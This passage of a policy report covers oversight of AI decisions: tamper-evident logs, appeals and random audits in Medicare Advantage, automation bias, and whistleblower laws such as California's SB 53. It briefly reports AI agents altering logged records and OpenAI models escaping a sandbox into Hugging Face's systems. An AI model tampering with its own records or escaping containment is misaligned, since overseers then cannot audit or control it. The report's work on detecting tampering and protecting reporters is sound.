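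The rule also has to cover sources that cannot provide an answer. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. According to Forden and colleagues, Russian satellites could be used to confirm that no missiles were leaving land-based fields in the United States, but they could not monitor the oceans where American submarines patrolled. Russian commanders therefore could not use the lack of a satellite signal from those areas to judge whether a submarine had launched a missile. Similarly, if a bank asks a lender about an old loan and gets no reply, it should record the answer as missing rather than treat the silence as confirmation.

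Operators can also learn from how often their sources disagree. Two sources that never disagree may share an origin that nobody has traced. If they disagree constantly, staff will start to ignore the warnings, and the operator needs to find out whether one source is faulty or the threshold for a warning is too strict.

### Records that the system cannot rewrite

Reviewers often examine a decision weeks or months later and have to rely on what someone saved at the time. Even a detailed log is not a separate source of evidence if the AI system can edit it. METR found that AI agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

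An operator must first guarantee that the system cannot write or change the record of its own actions. A separate program can record the system's inputs and outputs in a store that the system has no password for. The people who run the system should not be able to change that store either, since they may have something to hide.

Changes to the log must also be detectable. A common method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its recorded fingerprint and all later ones no longer match the log's contents. An operator that controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as the independent reviewer, who can later compare it with the log.

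Fingerprints cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. The reviewer can look for gaps by comparing the log with a count from a separate source. If a bank posted 1,040 refusal letters in March but its log contains 1,012 refusals, 28 decisions are missing from the log. For a developer's internal agents, the reviewer could compare the number of logged sessions with the billing records for the computers that ran the agents.

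Each entry also has to contain enough to reconstruct the decision: the inputs at the time, the version of the model, the score, and what the person who approved the decision could see. If Aisha's bank deletes the car loan from her file and keeps no earlier copy, nobody can show later that the loan caused the refusal, or find other applicants with the same error. The bank should add a correction alongside the original entry and keep both for at least as long as she can bring a challenge. Under Robodebt, the department demanded payslips far older than the ones it had told people to keep.

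A secure log can still contain false sensor readings, so reviewers also need separate evidence. The log shows them which evidence the system used. An operator can test whether a reviewer can detect tampering by asking an engineer to change some entries in a copy of the log, delete a few others, and give the copy to the reviewer without saying where the changes are.

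## Reviewing a contested decision

In June 2019 an American insurer refused to cover a CT scan for an 81-year-old woman with cancer of the lining of the womb. Her doctor wanted to see how far the disease had spread, but the insurer's criteria required signs that it was already advanced or had reached the cervix. The doctor appealed and sent more information, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. Physicians who later reviewed the file for federal inspectors concluded that the first request had contained enough evidence. The case comes from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG).

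The woman had a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide this coverage for a fixed payment per member, so they keep more money when they pay for less care. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance approval, called *prior authorisation*, for some services, and insurers increasingly use AI to handle these requests. The inspectors did not mention AI in their account of this case, but a reviewer would need to take the same steps whether or not AI was used.

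### From objection to outcome

At intake, someone records the person's objection, the evidence they have sent, and how soon a wrong decision would hurt them. That urgency sets the deadline. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had 14 days to decide an ordinary request, but 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger someone's health. Reviews need a similar shorter deadline for urgent cases. Under UK data protection law, an operator has a month to answer a challenge to an automated decision, and up to two more if the case is complex. Even one month would have been little better for this patient, who waited five weeks.

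Intake staff can also settle some cases themselves. Another insurer in the audit refused a Botox treatment over missing records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the doctor had sent those records with the request. Anyone who opened the file could have corrected the mistake.

The operator then decides whether to suspend the decision during the review. Suspension works well when a decision takes something away, because the benefit can continue or the account can stay open. Suspending the refusal of a scan doesn't give the patient a scan, so the insurer would have to approve it provisionally or review the case quickly. Simple chest scans in the audit cost about $150, so the insurer could often reasonably pay before the review ends. A long stay in a rehabilitation hospital costs far more, and the insurer could hardly recover the money from a sick patient, so a review within 72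 hours makes more sense. If the operator suspects fraud, it might hold back payments but leave the account open.

The reviewer should see the material in this order:

1. The objection, the original facts and any new evidence.
2. The rule that governs the decision.
3. The AI recommendation and the first decision-maker's notes, but only after the reviewer has written down a provisional answer with reasons.

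The governing rule may differ from the one the operator has been using. Many of the wrongful refusals in the audit came from insurers' own criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. A reviewer who applied the insurer's criteria would have upheld these refusals. The inspectors could not always tell whether the extra criteria were allowed, because the official guidance was vague. A later federal rule, covering plans from 2024 onward, made clear that insurers' criteria may not be stricter than Medicare's.

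A reviewer also needs enough time to read the file. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) cites ProPublica's reporting that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when approving batches of refusals, without patients' records in front of them. An operator can estimate the time needed by timing experienced staff as they decide a sample of cases without AI. If a case takes 20 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, one person can review 18 cases a day. An operator that receives 90 objections a day needs five reviewers, and if it employs only two, most reviews will probably be superficial.

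The reviewer should be able to replace the decision, as Australia's tribunal members could. If the reviewer can only return the case to the original team, the objector has to wait for the same people to reconsider it. The written reasons should state which facts the reviewer accepted, which rule applied, and why the AI recommendation was right or wrong. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the person also needs to know what evidence might change the answer and where to go next. In Medicare Advantage, an outside body automatically reviews every refusal that an insurer upholds on appeal. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that inspectors have suggested this encourages insurers to take the first appeal seriously. Large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals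 in Medicare Advantage in 2025. They reversed 47 per cent in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, where outside review is not automatic.

Finally, the operator provides a remedy. The cancer patient's remedy was the scan, and the remedy for someone who had already paid for a scan would include a refund. The operator should also look for other people affected by the same mistake. After the inspectors asked about a refused physiotherapy bill of $108, one insurer found a programming error that might have affected 163 other payment requests.

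### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Withholding the recommendation at first is a precaution against automation bias, which experiments have found even in experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

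People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the doctors who received only sound advice.

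People seem to accept more AI errors when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A reviewer who must write a long justification for every reversal, but can uphold a decision with one click, has a similar incentive to let errors stand. Requiring reasons for both outcomes removes that incentive.

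Some studies find no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made them wary. Because deferring to a human expert can also be a mistake, these results are a reason to withhold the first official's opinion from the reviewer as well as the AI's.

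There is less evidence on the effect of showing people the AI's advice before or after they form their own view, and it is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Selin Everett and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases. Average accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without the AI scored 75 per cent, and the AI alone scored 90.

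A provisional answer therefore makes reviewers more independent, but it does not reliably make them more accurate, and with a very good AI system it could make them slightly less accurate. Independence matters more in a contested case than in routine work, because the operator has already acted on the AI's opinion once and needs a different one. An operator that keeps both the provisional and final answers can also count how often wrong AI advice overturns a correct first answer. Emely Rosbach and colleagues did this in a study of automation bias in pathology. They had 28 specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, and found that wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7 per cent.

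Reviewers cannot be completely blind to the original decision, since an appeal against a refusal reveals the refusal. An operator can partly solve this by mixing appeals with other files, including some approvals, and withholding the covering letters until the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer.

### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. They generally allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. But the evidence suggests that people supervise algorithms badly, following wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. Supervision therefore fails to make the algorithm acceptable, yet the agency can still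 cite it when critics object. If something goes wrong, the employee who approved the output may take the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

Green proposes instead that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The best reply is that reviewing a contested case is easier than supervising every output. A supervisor sees a stream of mostly correct recommendations and usually has the same data as the system, while a reviewer sees fewer cases, and in each one somebody has said what is wrong and may have sent new evidence. Without appeals, the cancer patient would have had to pay for her scan or go without. Operators can also meet Green's demand for evidence by testing their reviewers and publishing the results.

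This reply is convincing about people who object to a decision, but it doesn't help those who never object. A Medicare Advantage insurer could point to a fair and generous appeals process even though nearly nine out of ten of its refusals are never appealed. Green's warning fully applies there, because reviewing a small share of decisions well may reassure people about all the others.

### What courts and regulators count as real review

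On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because a team in Krakow investigated each case after the software raised an alert. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber failed to show that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no example of the team speaking to a driver after the initial block and before deciding whether to close the account.

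Uber therefore could not avoid explaining the decisions by pointing to its human reviewers. The court also rejected its trade secrets argument, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Ola's drivers had asked about, among other things, a score that estimated their probability of fraud. The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information from both companies, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings. Uber did not fully comply, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

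The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar position in draft guidance from March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats a decision as solely automated unless a person is meaningfully involved in it. That person should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data. Occasionally checking a few decisions is not enough, since the rest would receive no human attention.

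An operator that does not involve people in this way must offer review afterwards. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should have all the relevant data the system used and consider anything the person submits. The operator should record each review and track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. The guidance is not yet final. The ICO planned to publish the final version in winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from 13 November, still described it as forthcoming.

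An operator could meet most of the ICO's criteria on paper by giving reviewers a training course and an override button. The Dutch court's approach is harder to satisfy because the court asked for evidence of what reviewers had done. Someone judging a review process can ask for the same evidence: how many people the reviewers contacted last year, how many decisions they changed, and what they knew when they changed them.

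### What appeals leave unknown

There are better public figures on appeals for Medicare Advantage than for most systems that use AI. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) draws on data that insurers must give the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

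The *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses, was about 81 per cent. This is not a reliable estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, as KFF points out.

Suppose the reviewers were always right, and a partial reversal counts as an error. Out of 100,000 refusals, people appeal 11,500 and win about 9,300. Nobody reviews the other 88,500, so based on the appeals figures, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 97.8 per cent, if all were wrong.

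More appeals would narrow the range, but only slowly. In June 2024, patients and doctors appealed against 18 per cent of refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people after a hospital stay. Insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed refusals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). The same calculation gives an error rate between 17 and 99 per cent. An average across all services also hides differences between them. Insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to a companion report cited in Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

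Nobody can repeat this calculation with the newest data, because insurers had to publish their overturn rates for 2025 but could leave out the number of appeals. The drop in the overturn rate from 80.7 to 67 per cent may not reflect a real change, because the later figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

### Auditing 400 decisions

A *random audit* checks decisions chosen by chance, whether or not anyone objected to them. It includes people who never appealed, in proportion to their numbers. If auditors find a share *p* of wrong decisions in a random sample of *n*, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

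1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If reviewers examine 400 refusals and find 52 wrong, or 13 per cent, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 10 and 16 per cent. The margin is widest when half the decisions are wrong, and even then it is under 5 points.

| Evidence about 100,000 refusals | Refusals that could be wrong |
|---|---|
| 11,500 appeals, of which about 9,300 succeed | 9,300 to 97,800 |
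| Random audit of 400, of which 52 are wrong | About 9,700 to 16,300 |

The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of refusals, so 400 cases would work as well for four million refusals as for 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. An operator that wants a separate figure for each service or region needs a sample of this size for each one, which quickly becomes expensive.

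The inspectors' 2022 audit is a real example. They drew a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were suitable for review. An estimated 13.3 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should normally have been approved, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. The interval is wider than the formula would give for 247 cases, partly because the inspectors took proportionally fewer files from the insurers with the most refusals, to spare them the paperwork.

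Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrongful refusals within three months, though they reversed every one in the sample that was appealed. KFF found that people appealed against 7.5 per cent of refusals that year and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. The audit estimated that roughly one in eight refusals was wrong, so the overturn rate on its own could make wrongful refusals seem far more common than they were.

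AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading and noted that insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Wrongful refusals were 13 per cent of the remaining 5 per cent, or less than 1 per cent of all requests, but the inspectors calculated that, if the week was typical, these 15 insurers wrongly refused about 85,000 requests a year.

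The audit may also have understated the problem. One physician's view that a service was unnecessary was normally enough to decide the case in the insurer's favour, but three had to agree to find it necessary. The auditors also relied on files supplied by the insurers and saw the insurers' reasons for refusing. A stricter audit would hide those reasons at first and ask the patients' doctors for the original records.

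These figures don't show what share of the refusals AI produced. The inspectors sorted the wrongful refusals by cause, such as extra criteria or unnecessary requests for documents, but did not report how many began with an algorithm's recommendation. The closest evidence concerns naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, whose nH Predict software has attracted much of the criticism of AI in this field. In June 2024 naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care and refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. Neither figure separates the effect of the software from that of the staff, and Economy for Everyone concedes that nobody has established that nH Predict was the main cause of the increase in UnitedHealth's refusals. Insurers could answer the question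 by recording, for every refusal, whether software recommended it and whether anyone disagreed.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The calculations so far assume that reviewers and auditors are right, but their agreement with the AI does not prove that they are. In 2019 the ICO advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed the case, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This is a sensible warning sign, but if a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and so will a careless one who overturns one case in 20 at random.

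An operator can test reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their queue. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. An insurer could take closed cases that several doctors had agreed on, remove the names, and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. Others should carry a correct recommendation, since otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. The planted cases should resemble the errors that matter, such as a refusal based on a criterion that isn't in Medicare's rules, or a record that the software overlooked. Reviewers should know that the operator plants cases, but not which ones, and the operator must make sure that no planted decision reaches a real patient.

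Suppose the insurer plants 60 wrongful refusals among the files in its 400-case audit, and the auditors catch 48, or 80 per cent. They also condemn 2 per cent of the planted refusals that were correct. The insurer can use these results to adjust the audit. If *s* is the share of wrong decisions the auditors catch and *f* is the share of correct ones they condemn, then

true error rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

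With an observed rate of 13 per cent, this gives 0.11 / 0.78, or about 14 per cent. If the auditors had caught only 60 per cent of the planted errors, the estimate would rise to 19 per cent. A test of 60 cases leaves a margin of about 10 points around the 80 per cent catch rate, so the insurer should keep adding cases every month.

Planting errors in case files to test reviewers can also distort the results. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for objects on a screen missed 30 per cent of them when they appeared in 1 per cent of images, but only 7 per cent when they appeared in half. If the same holds for case files, many planted errors will make reviewers more alert than usual. This helps temporarily, but it will inflate their scores unless the operator keeps planted errors about as rare as real ones. Reviewers may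 also learn to recognise the planted files, so someone should occasionally ask them to guess which ones they are.

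## Protecting insiders who report

Reviewers and evaluators can ask an operator for records, but they have to know what to ask for. An employee may already know which test the operator skipped or which files it left out. But she risks more than an outsider by telling anyone, because the operator can dismiss her. A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids employers to punish, for example by dismissal or demotion.

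### When a danger breaks no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. These laws work for many AI decisions about individuals, because a rule usually governs those decisions. For example, someone at a Medicare Advantage insurer who discovers that its software refuses scans on stricter grounds than Medicare allows can cite the federal rule it breaks. An engineer at a frontier AI developer who has good evidence of a serious danger often has no violation to report, because few laws limit what a model may be capable of or specify how securely a company must confine it during tests.

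In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the OpenAI models that escaped from a sandbox and reached Hugging Face's systems. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Federal law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI safety seldom qualify.

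Legislators can close this gap by protecting people who report dangers as well as those who report breaches of the law. They can also impose safety duties on developers, so that more dangers involve a breach. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, does some of both.

### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies may qualify by now, but companies seldom publish how many calculations they use in training, so an employee may not know whether the law applies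 to her employer.

An insider's rights also depend on her job. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. Only a *covered employee*, which SB 53 defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading of this definition could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model is one kind of critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. A court may eventually decide between these readings, but probably only after someone has reported a danger and lost her job.

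A developer could remove the doubt by telling each employee in writing whether it considers her covered. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, but they can do this with a workplace poster, which wouldn't show an individual employee whether she is covered.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can therefore tell the authorities when a company breaks its published promises or misdescribes its safety work. However, as with Illinois's compliance audits, the company writes the promises itself and can withdraw one by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

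For a danger that breaks no law, the threshold is high. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
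- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

A fault that might kill 40 people at once, or hundreds in separate incidents, falls below the threshold. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however much damage it does. The employee who foresaw the sandbox escape could have described an autonomous cyberattack, but she would also have needed grounds to expect harm that met the threshold.

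SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. The Institute for Law & AI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, but it is still difficult to apply to an uncertain risk. Suppose a researcher estimates a 1 per cent chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people. The possible incident is far above the threshold, but SB 53 does not specify whether a 1 per cent chance makes the risk material.

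The law limits where an insider can take her report. She can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can start with any of them. The list leaves out journalists. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because developers report their own safety incidents there. The general statute lets employees report breaches of the law to any government agency, so the office's omission matters only when no law has been broken. In those cases, the Attorney General also has no clear mandate to intervene.

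Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify who should run it. If four people saw the results of an experiment, their manager can probably guess who made the report. An outside firm could receive reports and remove identifying details, but this does little when only a few people could have known about the finding.

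The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. Anonymous reporters can receive these updates only through a two-way system, such as a numbered mailbox. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report. When Colleen Taylor warned about Robodebt, her concerns stayed with the people responsible for the scheme. The quarterly requirement makes it harder for a developer's directors to say that nobody told them, although SB 53 does not require them to act.

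An insider needs only good faith to use this process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the anonymous channel, but has no claim under SB 53's rule against retaliation if her name gets out and the company punishes her.

Retaliation is hard to prove because managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for reporting a danger. SB 53 therefore divides the *burden of proof*, the duty to convince the court. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons.

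An employee who faces retaliation for reporting can ask a court to order the company to stop while her case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend it. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. These provisions are probably a stronger deterrent than the state's penalty for retaliation, which SB 53 left at a maximum of $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. By comparison, a company that breaks its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million.

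SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Under American securities law, they receive between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The same percentages of SB 53's largest fine would come to between $100,000 and $300,000, much less than the equity some AI researchers could lose. This kind of reward also would not help someone who reports a lawful danger, because there would be no fine. A legislature that wanted to reward such warnings would have to use other funds.

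### A researcher, a contractor and an evaluator

Imagine that a large developer in San Francisco is about to release a model. Its tests suggest that the model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and people who try to get around the safeguards succeed about one time in ten. Three people know these results. The company's framework does not say how well the safeguards must work, so releasing the model would not break any promise.

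The safety researcher designed the tests, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, and help with a biological weapon is one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. Before reporting, she should write down why one attack could injure more than 50 people and how the test results support this. She can then use the anonymous channel or go straight to the Attorney General, and sue if the company demotes her. Her position would be much worse if she had found that the model encouraged lonely users to harm themselves, because even hundreds of deaths would not come from a single incident, and none of the three kinds of conduct would apply.

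The contractor spent a year attacking the model's safeguards for the developer through her own one-person business, and she may know their weaknesses better than the researcher does. But SB 53 and the general statute protect only employees. If she worked full-time for the developer, she might persuade a court that she was legally its employee, but she would have to report before knowing whether the court would agree. The developer could also let her contract expire.

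If the framework had promised that the safeguards would stop 99 per cent of attacks, any employee of the company could report the broken promise to the state with legal protection. The contractor who discovered the failure would still lack that protection because she was not an employee.

An outside evaluator may work in the developer's office but be employed by a nonprofit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers who make reports or take part in government investigations. The developer could cancel the evaluator's access the day after she makes a report. As a member of the public, she may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review developers' reports and can choose whether to review hers. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone usually does not qualify as a critical safety incident.

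Her protection has to come from the contract between her employer and the developer. The contract should state that she may report a serious danger to named authorities, even if no law has been broken, and that the developer will not end or reduce her employer's access in response. A clause preserving her existing whistleblowing rights would achieve little, because she has hardly any.

### Agreements that keep staff quiet

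Many employees sign *confidentiality agreements*, which forbid them to pass on company information. Developers have good reasons to use these, since a leaked model or security flaw could be dangerous. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids someone to criticise the company, even using facts that are already public, so it is much harder to justify on safety grounds.

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the company backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block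 us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that prevent criticism about risk. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a promise not to punish anyone who went public after this process had failed.

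SB 53 grants part of this. Its internal channel leads to the board, and developers may not make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the people on its list. But it provides no independent expert organisation to hear concerns, and it does not protect public warnings. Under SB 53, someone in Kokotajlo's position would have a safer way to alert the state than he had, but the company could still make that person's shares depend on signing an agreement that allows reports to the Attorney General and forbids criticism in the press.

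An outsider judging a developer can ask for its standard employment and exit agreements. These should contain a clear exception for reports to authorities, including reports of dangers that break no law, and nobody should lose shares for using it. Mandatory arbitration is a warning sign because it moves disputes about retaliation from a public court to a private hearing. The agreements should also let staff show documents to a lawyer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' employees, suggests consulting a lawyer before using even an internal channel.

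### How other laws compare

| Law | Status | Who can report | Must the danger break a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Any employee for breaches, covered employees for catastrophic risk | No, if the risk is catastrophic |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, protections start in January 2027 | Much as in California | No, if the risk is catastrophic; the state's general law sets a lower threshold |
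| New York RAISE Act | Amended in March 2026, starts in January 2027 | No whistleblower section; general law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors | No, under the general law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act Article 87 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Yes |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025, still a bill in August 2026 | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | No |

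Illinois largely copied California's rules, including the anonymous channel and monthly updates. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients, correcting California's omission. It leaves out California's provisions on the burden of proof, court orders and lawyers' fees. It creates no right to sue over violations, so an employee who suffered retaliation would probably rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

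She might prefer that law anyway. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, requires only a good-faith belief, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is evidently another. Connecticut has also adopted protections modelled on California's, and its ban on retaliation starts in October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

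In New York, by contrast, legislators removed the section of the original RAISE Act bill that protected employees and contractors who reported safety risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that it believed state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* did not restore the section. The governor signed S. 8828 in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

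Bores was largely right about who can report and what they can report. The labour law, set out in New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects former employees and self-employed contractors, and applies to any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The contractor in San Francisco would be better off in New York, but before going to the authorities she would normally have to tell a supervisor and allow reasonable time to fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger were serious and imminent, or if she reasonably believed that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knew about the danger and would do nothing.

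If she sued, the court could order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. It could also make her pay the company's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact. New York's law does not give her an anonymous channel, monthly updates or a route to the board, so removing the section from RAISE left her with less protection.

The European Union protects more kinds of people than California does, but fewer kinds of report. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers contractors and their staff, as well as relatives whom an employer might punish in a whistleblower's place. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's lack of protection for relatives could discourage reports, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in the AI industry.

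Reports under the Directive must concern a breach, but this requirement is less limiting than it would be in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who finds a grave danger that her company has ignored will often have found a breach. She can report it to the AI Office through an online tool. Kodama and Chen listed that tool in January 2026, about six months before people reporting breaches of the AI Act gained enforceable protection. They say the protection applies to employees whose contracts fall under EU law, which excludes most staff in California.

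Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice separately promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risk, if the person learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise applies even if there has been no breach, and its wording may be broad enough to include contractors. An unpaid evaluator might have to argue that her work was "for" the developer. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

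The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the most for American employees of frontier developers. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the danger involved mass casualties. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the current proposals would also protect both internal and external reports and forbid companies from making employees agree to arbitration in advance. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August.

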